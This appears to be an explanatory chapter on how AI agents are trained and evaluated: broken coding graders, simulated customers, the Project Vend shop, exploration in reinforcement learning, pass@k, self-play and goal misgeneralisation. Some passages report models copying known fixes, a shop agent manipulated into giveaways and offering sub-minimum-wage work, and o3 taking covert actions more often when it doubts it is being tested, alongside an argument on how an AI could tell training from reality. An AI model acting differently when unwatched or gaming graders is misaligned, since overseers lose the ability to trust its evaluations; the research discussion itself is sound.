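Language models have had the most practice with automatic graders in coding, and audits in 2026 showed that some of these graders are unreliable. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, turns bugs that programmers have already fixed into tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a fix must pass some of the project's tests that failed before it, and must still pass others that already passed, to show that it has broken nothing else. For the improved version it released in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

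OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of those 138 still had tests that rejected correct solutions, or about one in six problems in the whole set. In a task from the project pylint, the tests tried to import a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name failed. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

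This audit concentrated on problems that a model often failed, where overly strict tests show up. Tests that accept bad solutions are more likely to be found in problems that models pass. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tried could reproduce some of the original human fixes, which suggests that the models had seen them in training.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the public tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound tasks could score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed them because a test was too lenient, because it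 guessed an unstated requirement, or because it already knew the solution.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after discovering that some models copied fixes from the project histories included in the tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees feared the same kind of copying in training. In a separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum author judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable, partly because the tests required the exact class names the original programmers had chosen.

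Training with overly narrow tests would reward the wrong skill. Suppose eight attempts all fix a bug correctly, but only one happens to use the name the tests require. The average score is 0.125, so GRPO gives the passing attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other seven about −0.38. Training will then make the required name more likely and correct solutions with other names less likely. Over many such tasks, a model could get better at guessing what test authors expect without getting better at repairing software.

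Even sound tests cover only part of what programmers care about. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but none of it was ready to use. Reviewers found missing tests, poor documentation and hard-to-maintain code, and estimated that even the passing solutions needed about 26 more minutes of work on average.

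In a larger METR study from 2026, maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests and would have rejected about half of them. This shows that a grader based on tests rewards many solutions that maintainers wouldn't accept. It doesn't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had no chance to revise their solutions after criticism, as a human contributor normally would. The solutions also came from models released up to late 2025, and newer ones may write more acceptable code.

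### Language models in the role of customers

For tasks that involve conversation, developers usually have a second language model play the user. It receives a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes, and a few personal details, then talks to the agent until the matter is settled. This costs little and can be repeated as often as needed, but unlike many real customers, language models tend to write clearly, stay polite and supply information when asked.

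Xu and colleagues tried to make simulated requests less like lists of instructions. They had a language model remove details that the agent could work out, add some ambiguity and replace exact names with references to earlier parts of the conversation. In a small comparison with 250 training conversations of each kind, this raised BFCL scores by 0.4 to 1 point. BFCL doesn't test agents with human users, so these scores can't show how much closer the requests came to real ones.

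Their full results on τ²-Bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, are more worrying. Training raised the two larger models' average scores, but all three models became worse at telecom support, where the agent has to guide the customer through steps on a phone. The largest model's success rate on these tasks fell from 21.93% to 13.16%. Practice conversations with one kind of simulated person had not prepared the models for another kind, and this test did not yet involve real people.

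In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who played the customer in shopping tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with human customers, simulated ones made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a developer can't correct for simulation by adjusting every score by the same amount.

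In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous and colleagues tried to build a more realistic user simulator by training a model on the human side of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics problems when an ordinary assistant model played the user, but only 57.4% when the new model did. In this setting, the more realistic simulated users were harder to help. Developers could also train agents against such a simulator, but it learned from conversations with older chatbots, and people may learn to phrase requests differently as agents improve.

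### A simulated shop and a real one

Customers can make a simple task like selling snacks much more complex. In Vending-Bench, a benchmark the company Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from prices, the day of the week, the season and the weather.

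Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, while the one human who tried the task finished with $844. But some of the model's runs failed completely. In one, the agent decided to close the business, mistook the continuing daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

A month later, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock and prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The business lost money, shrinking from roughly $1,000 to less than $800 after about a month.

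In Vending-Bench, a customer can only buy an item at the posted price or leave it, so an agent practising there never has to refuse a discount. Customers in the office could bargain and make requests. They asked for discounts and often got them, even after the agent had announced that it would stop giving them. Someone asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed, so the agent stocked metal cubes and sold them below cost. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

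In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Since the model, tools and rules all changed, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better training. Anthropic attributed much of it to the stricter procedures.

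Customers still found weaknesses. The agents were ready to sign a contract for a large quantity of onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trade in onion futures. When someone reported thefts, the shopkeeper offered them a security job below the legal minimum wage. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a similar machine in their newsroom, persuaded it to give away its stock and a games console, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

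People at an AI company and journalists writing about AI enjoy testing a machine's limits, so ordinary shoppers would probably have caused less trouble. But anyone who can make money by fooling a shop's agent has a stronger motive than either group. Experience with real people and companies can improve a simulation. For example, Andon Labs has since released a second version of Vending-Bench, with dishonest suppliers, delayed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

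### Telling a test from real use

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that an environment is artificial. If it can tell Staynb from Airbnb, it can learn one way of behaving for the copy and another for the real site, and training scores will not reveal the difference. Copies offer many clues, such as a date that never changes, the absence of other customers, and messages that all concern the task. Pandya and colleagues kept the calendar and data in Echoverse fixed to make tasks repeatable.

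Current models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and session records, some from tests and some from real use. They scored how reliably each model told the two apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Both Gemini and the humans did better on material showing an agent at work than on ordinary chats.

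Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found in 2025 that a model's recognition that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. They trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to a task. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also remarked more often in its written reasoning that it was probably in a test. The researchers then varied how much the reasoning discussed being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the model thought it was in a test and more common when it didn't. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and the model might take covert actions more often in ordinary use than the 0.4% rate suggests.

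Some people have proposed using such uncertainty to keep a powerful AI under control. If it could never rule out that it was still in training, where its operators would detect and penalise a betrayal, it might always behave well. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this hopeless for a system much more intelligent than people. He argues that reality is the first environment the AI would encounter that is large enough to explain how it and its makers came to exist, and the first with far more computing power than the AI has. The AI could check for that computing power by experiment, for instance by observing how fluids flow. And if it made exceptionally clever trades on a stock market, its makers could hardly fake the billion human-level reactions that would follow within a day.

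Soares argues that developers could conceal all this only by altering the AI's thoughts whenever it came close to the truth, which would become harder as the AI became more capable. Anyone who understood its mind well enough to do that could instead build a system they didn't need to deceive. His argument concerns superintelligence, and a booking agent can't run physics experiments to find out where it is. But it needs much less evidence than that to tell an unfinished copy of a website from a busy real one. Recognising a test doesn't by itself make a system dangerous, since a system whose goal is to do its job well has no reason to act differently once it knows the work is real.

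An agent trained in copied software may also mistake a real system for a copy and treat the damage it does there as part of an exercise. In 2026, some test environments turned out to be connected to real systems.

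## How much of an environment ordinary training explores

An agent learns only from what happens in its own attempts, so even a perfect copy of a website gives it no practice with a page it never opens. Most training relies on *undirected exploration*, in which an agent finds new behaviour only because its actions vary by chance. *Naive training*, which combines undirected exploration with a score based only on the final result, can leave large parts of an environment unvisited.

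### Finding a reward by chance

Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor with 20 pairs of doors. One door in each pair leads on and the other ends the attempt, and the only reward lies behind the last pair. An agent that picks doors at random will reach the reward about once in a million attempts (2²⁰). If it makes 64 attempts before each update of its weights, it will need about 16,000 updates on average to see its first success, and every attempt before that will score zero. Each further pair of doors doubles the expected number of updates. If the grader instead gave a point for every correct door, half of all attempts would earn something, and the agent could learn the doors one after another.

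The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has a similar structure. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what a player has to do before scoring: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy, climb another ladder and pick up a key. DQN, a program that learned many Atari games by mixing in random actions, still scored zero after 200 million frames. Later programs got into more rooms because their designers added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. But an agent could use up the bonus around a promising spot, wander off, and then get no bonus for going back.

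Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman (2019), in *Go-Explore*, made going back a separate step:

1. The program keeps an archive of places it has reached, each with a saved copy of the game at that point. It shrinks every screen to a coarse picture, so that screens that look roughly alike count as one place.
2. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has rarely visited.
3. It loads the saved game and takes random actions from there.
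4. It adds any new places to the archive, along with better routes to old ones.

The actions in the third step are as random as before, but they start from the edge of what the program has already explored. In the corridor, the program would pass each pair of doors after two tries on average and reach the reward after about 40 tries instead of a million. Once the program has found a high-scoring route, a network learns to imitate it under varied conditions. In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore scored over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous record. With knowledge of the game built in, such as the player's position, it averaged over 650,000.

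A copied website can offer the same kind of saved starting point, but its developer would have to decide which situations count as different places. Two checkout pages can look identical even though one will charge the card twice. The jump from 43,000 to 650,000 points suggests that this decision matters a lot.

### What a group of attempts can teach

When developers train language models on tasks with checkable answers, which they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they usually leave exploration to chance as well. In GRPO, the method behind the worked example of the London booking, all the exploration happens while the model writes its group of answers, often 8 or 16, and draws each token at random according to its own probabilities. The scores then only make the tokens in those answers more or less likely. If each answer scores 1 or 0 and a fraction p of the group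 succeeds, the advantages are:

A(success) = √((1 − p) / p)  and  A(failure) = −√(p / (1 − p))

When one of 64 attempts succeeds, the successful answer has an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13, so a single success is enough to push the model strongly toward that answer. But if all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model doesn't even learn to avoid what it just did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to produce only failures.

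The chance of at least one success in a group of n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the model's success rate on the problem:

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 5% |

Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for a minimum success rate of roughly 2%. At that rate, a group of 64 attempts usually includes at least one success for the model to learn from. Even when a rarer answer turns up, a limit called clipping keeps the model from learning much from it in one update. If an update can change a token's probability by at most a fifth, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%.

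Training with more attempts per problem can help, but it takes more computation. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates with 16 attempts per problem. It improved again with 512 attempts per problem, while further training with 16 made it worse. They concluded that some supposed limits of reinforcement learning come from using too few attempts. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found no such steady gain on a different model, whose average accuracy was 45.4% after training with 8 attempts per problem, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64. A solution with probability p takes 1/p attempts to find on average, so finding very rare solutions by adding attempts soon requires too much computation.

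### New solutions or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve now and then. Most of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented test with two problems shows how training can raise the score for one attempt and lower the score for many:

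| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the *base models* they started from on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Six different algorithms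 gave similar results, and raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped only slightly.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities came from their base models and were limited by them. They found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning solved problems that its base model could not.

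*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this view with a small test. Researchers picked 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they gave the base model 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29.

Researchers at Nvidia disagreed in 2025, arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and that longer training does find new kinds of solution. Their recipe, ProRL, trained a small model for thousands of updates on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the two sides in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. They showed that the expected update to a token is proportional to its current probability, so if the model hardly ever tries a token, its probability barely changes, however good it is. Early training therefore strengthens the best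 of the common choices. Once a common choice has almost all the probability, it is no longer much better than the average, and a rare choice that does better can start to gain probability. On this account, training first narrows what a model can do and may widen it later, if the rare choice has survived until then.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a clearer case of a new ability. A model failed every attempt at a family of programming problems, so all-or-nothing scores gave it nothing to learn from. The researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed, then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 updates the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Reinforcement learning can therefore take a model well beyond what it could do before, but in this case it first needed a score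 that rewarded partial success.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with BroRL, examined the ProRL models problem by problem. It gave the models before and after training up to 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 problems. The second ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. Both numbers were much smaller in models with 14 billion parameters, one of which had 8 gains and 23 losses. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats such losses as a trade-off for doing better on the first attempt.

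These losses are small compared with the 2,388 problems that the ProRL model and its base model both solved, and on many of those the trained model was far more reliable. In one graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate on the first attempt from 12% to 96%. In a leg-counting task, training raised it from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% of the problems and the trained model 30%.

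A solution can also be new because it combines old skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), researchers trained models on two mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that required both. For some pairs, such as greatest common divisors and roots of polynomials, the training didn't help. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that required an entirely different strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model learned to solve chains of three to five sub-problems if it had first seen examples with two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning didn't help, even though the model could solve each sub-problem separately. *Select and Improve* also notes that an earlier study found the opposite, so the result seems to depend on details of the task.

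### What pass@k can and cannot show

Although one success proves that a model can reach an answer, a model could fail any number of times and still be capable of it. As with fatal crashes, after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, so a model that has failed 8,192 times could still succeed once in 2,700 attempts. In principle, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so a base model could write any solution eventually, and it is more useful to ask how many attempts it would need.

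Chance also affects the counts of problems gained and lost. Suppose a problem had a true success rate of 1 in 8,192 both before and after training. With 8,192 attempts each time, there would be a 23% chance of counting it as gained and a 23% chance of counting it as lost. Some of Wu and colleagues' gains and losses may have arisen this way. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain why they found 175 losses and only 48 gains.

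In mathematics, a model can also guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME, a competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read through the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school-level problems, at least one answer contained valid reasoning. They found similar results in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is almost impossible.

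Pass@k does not show which method a model used, so comparing pass@k scores can miss changes in method. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. They classified solutions by structure, meaning the order in which the calculations fit together. After reinforcement learning, their models could use structures that had not occurred in training, though some remained difficult.

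A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who has no grader to pick out the correct attempt. A traveller can't let an agent make 256 bookings and keep the correct one. If training raises the success rate on a task from 0.1% to 90%, the agent has, for practical purposes, gained the ability. Pass@k for large k matters more to developers, because later training can only build on solutions that the model still finds.

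### How equally good solutions disappear

Training often makes one correct method disappear, even though its goal doesn't favour any correct method over another. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, attribute this to chance. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra or by geometry, and both methods work equally well. In a group of eight answers, three succeed by algebra, one succeeds by geometry and four fail. Each success has an advantage of +1, so algebra receives three times as much reinforcement as geometry. The next group will probably contain more algebra, which makes the group after that even more lopsided.

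The researchers simulated this with 300 possible answers, some of which were correct, and each correct answer used one of two methods. In 832 of 900 runs, one method became so rare within 1,000 updates that it appeared less than once per group on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates. Real models have far more possible answers, but the mechanism requires only small groups and some random variation.

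Developers often measure *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, to check for lost variety. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) show in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that this can mislead, because entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes. When they counted distinct correct methods instead, variety had shrunk in every trained model for which they had enough data. They trained each model only once, and they call the link between this loss and lower pass@k exploratory. During training, one model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. Because nearly all its attempts then failed, the scores gave it hardly any signal to help it recover.

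Several methods from 2026 aim to stop training from losing rare solutions. Li, Galhotra and Cardie store varied correct answers from the base model and train on them again when the model becomes less likely to produce them. In a model with half a billion parameters, average pass@8 was 46.9% with this method and 45.4% with ordinary GRPO, while pass@1 was about the same. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) vary the model's weights instead of its answers. They test many slightly altered copies and move the weights towards those that score well. When they trained on easy problems, GRPO scored below the base model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Their method did better on average with many attempts but improved less on the first attempt.

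Other methods push the model into answers it would rarely start by itself. Lee and colleagues add a short hint to each attempt, such as the name of a theorem. With 8 attempts per problem, this gave about the same accuracy as 32 attempts without hints. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sometimes has a smaller, weaker model write the first steps, which the larger model must then continue. Even a poor opening can help, because fewer groups of attempts are then all successes or all failures. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) trains a set of openings that steer the model towards different methods, without changing the model's weights.

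Cai and colleagues find problems that the model fails to solve in 256 attempts, or solves only after many, and show it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them before resuming reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than in the base models, whereas ordinary training had lowered it by half a point. But the method depends on having a teacher who can already solve these problems.

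### A better start than random choice

A pretrained model's attempts are far from random, which is the main objection to the corridor calculation. If an agent has a 90% chance of choosing the right door each time, it gets through all 20 pairs in 12% of its attempts, so a group of 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success. A model that has read millions of solutions starts most mathematics and programming problems in roughly this position, so undirected exploration needs to find only small improvements. This is probably why such a simple training method has worked well for language models despite failing badly in Montezuma's Revenge.

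However, the chances at each step multiply, so a single unfamiliar step can undo the advantage. If the agent has a 90% chance at 19 pairs of doors but only a 0.01% chance at the last, it succeeds about once in 74,000 attempts. Training data contains many worked solutions to algebra problems, but probably far fewer step-by-step records of someone getting a refund through a hotel's cancellation form.

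A developer who knows about such a gap can often close it with partial scores, worked examples or a different starting point. Unnoticed gaps, such as a cancellation page that no task on Staynb requires, are harder to close because the training scores look excellent despite them.

### What self-play misses

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so it faces a stronger opponent every time it improves. But it practises only the situations that it and its copies bring about.

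KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by self-play. In 2022, a group including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a second program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The second program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it played ordinary Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

Its best-known trick relies on encirclement. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring until it's too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the group, learned the strategy and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help during the games. The trick also worked against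 programs that other teams had trained separately, so the weakness was not specific to KataGo's training run. Strong players have little reason to build such rings against each other, which would explain why self-play gave these programs so little practice with them.

KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, a follow-up study by several of the same researchers tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training new attackers and retraining the program against them, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against them. Most of the new attacks were further variations on encirclement. Go has fixed rules and a board of 361 points, and its programs have played millions of games. If self-play leaves such gaps in Go, it will probably leave larger ones in the real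 world, where opponents can act in many more ways.

DeepMind had faced a related problem with AlphaStar, which reached the highest league of human players in StarCraft II in 2019. Random play would almost never produce a sensible strategy, so AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. Ordinary self-play after that can cycle through the same strategies. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock loses to one that learns paper, which loses to one that learns scissors, which loses to rock. Each new agent beats the last, but none gets better overall, and the newest may lose to a strategy the system beat long before.

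DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents with different roles. The *main agents*, which were meant to become strong all-round players, played against one another and against earlier members of the league, more often against those that were hard for them to beat. The *main exploiters* only had to find weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter could specialise in a risky early attack that would fail against a careful opponent, and when the attack worked, the main agents had to learn a defence. The *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. DeepMind also reset exploiters from time to time so that they would look for new weaknesses.

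An exploiter in the league does much the same job as the program that beat KataGo, but during training. This directed exploration exposes weaknesses that balanced play between strong agents would not. It is still limited to weaknesses that an exploiter can learn to find using the actions the game allows.

### Goals that training leaves open

An agent can master its environment without learning what its designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same actions and the same score. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the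 level. They could still jump over obstacles and avoid monsters, but they used those skills for a different goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, so a raw success rate can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers suggest that the trained agent did better only because it was better at staying alive, and they observed that it did not seek out the coin. The 2021 experiment gave a slightly more favourable result, because even agents that had only seen the coin at the right end missed it less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have.

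The two rules have the same R(π, e) in every environment where p(e) is above zero, so they also have the same value of the training goal, J_train. Which rule the agent learns therefore depends on something other than the scores, such as which is easier for its network to represent, and going right is simpler than finding a coin.

Scores also do not constrain what an agent does in situations it never meets in training, whether because the environment lacks them or because the agent never reaches them. For example, if the correct flat on Staynb were always the first search result, an agent could earn full marks by booking the first result, and no one would notice until it used a site that ordered its results differently.

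Another 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end would not separate the two goals, but a small change of the right kind can. In the 2021 experiment, agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere even when training varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level. But the researchers knew which two goals they wanted to tell apart, and a developer who hasn't thought of the second goal has no reason to move the coin.

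## Whether a system can adapt after training ends

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin when its position changed, and the real world keeps changing too, whether or not anyone uses AI. A trained system can adapt by looking up new information or working out changed rules during use; otherwise, someone has to change its weights.

### Knowledge with a cutoff date

A language model's built-in knowledge ends at its *cutoff*, the date of the latest material in its training data. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came out in autumn 2026 with a cutoff in March of that year, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, so it was about half a year out of date at release. Google also warns that the model's knowledge may be older in some fields. In 2024, Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues found that one reason for such gaps is that a fresh copy of the web consists largely of old pages. A model trained on it may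 therefore have older knowledge of a subject than its cutoff suggests.

In 2025, Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren tested models on questions generated from each day's news between 2020 and 2024. Accuracy fell as the questions moved further from the models' training data. Giving the models earlier news articles could improve their answers, but accuracy still declined over time. The tested models are now old, and current ones can search the web themselves.

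In software, a different problem is that models learn habits from years of code written for other versions of a library, and these habits interfere with following the documentation they are given. GitChameleon 2.0, a test that Diganta Misra and colleagues published in 2025, has 328 short programming problems, each tied to a particular version of a Python library. The leading commercial models of the time solved only about half of them. Documentation for the right version raised some models' scores by around ten percentage points, but they still failed many of the problems. Newer models probably do better, but they still face this conflict.

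Search also helps only if the agent can tell when to search. A booking agent reads today's price from the page, so a price rise since its training cutoff does no harm. But if a city has since banned lets of less than a month, the booking page may look the same as before, with nothing to prompt the agent to check. An agent could look up every rule before every booking, but this would be slow, and most searches would find nothing new.

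Retraining updates the knowledge itself. *TiC-LM*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple and elsewhere, tested ways to do this with less computing, using 114 successive snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024. The researchers trained one model on each snapshot in turn, mixing in older text. This model predicted unseen web text about as well as models retrained from scratch, with 2.6 times less computing. The older text was crucial for general web pages but less useful in some specialised fields. This makes sense for a subject like programming, where a new version of a piece of software often replaces the old one and remembering both can cause mistakes.

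Developers can also release models more often. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* describes how a laboratory can take a model from the middle of a long reinforcement learning run, add safety training, and release it. The model doesn't learn from its users, although to them it looks like one that keeps learning. More training on old tasks doesn't add knowledge of recent events either. Even if each release included fresh text, a laboratory that needed six months to prepare a model and replaced it every two months would still be offering models whose latest knowledge was six to eight months old.

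### Learning the rules within a session

Some changes are too local or too recent for any website to describe. An agent may still cope through *in-context adaptation*, which means adjusting within one session without any change to its weights. The agent that tried one of two doors and remembered the result did this in miniature. A developer can train the same habit in four steps:

1. The program draws an environment with rules that the agent can't see.
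2. The agent gets several tries. The environment resets between them, but the agent's memory does not.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights according to the total score over all the tries.
4. The program clears the memory and draws another environment.

This makes early experiments worthwhile. If an experiment lowers the score by one point on the first try and raises it by two on each of the next four, the total rises by seven, and training makes such experiments more likely.

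DeepMind applied this on a large scale in 2023 with its Adaptive Agent, or AdA. The agent trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with about 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, which differed in layout, goals and rules about what happens when objects touch. The training program favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point. In one test task, the object the agent had to hold didn't exist at the start. A hidden rule created it when the right two objects touched, and another rule made the wrong pair disappear.

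AdA improved over a few tries at about the same pace as human players on hand-designed tasks it had not trained on. Larger networks, longer memory and a larger pool of training tasks all helped. These results supported the case for varied training tasks, but every test task used the same simulated world and the same kinds of rules as the training.

### Games that nobody explains

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests adaptation in less familiar settings. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. An agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. At release, the highest score among leading models was 0.50%, as later corrected.

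In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark's standard test setup and 99.9% on a second setup, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second setup uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the session when it gets long. The table gives results for different amounts of reasoning.

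| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights were the same in both columns. With the provider's context management, the model completed almost every level even at the lowest reasoning setting, but on the standard setup no amount of reasoning made up for what the notes left out. How well a model adapts within a session therefore depends heavily on what information the surrounding software preserves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same pattern in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense long sessions.

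Astra's play looked like deliberate adaptation rather than trial and error. With the provider's context management and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a separate test where it could run code, it began a maze game with guards by writing a program to find routes. It then added programs for fights and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize found that a model which understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person, though it had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could win.

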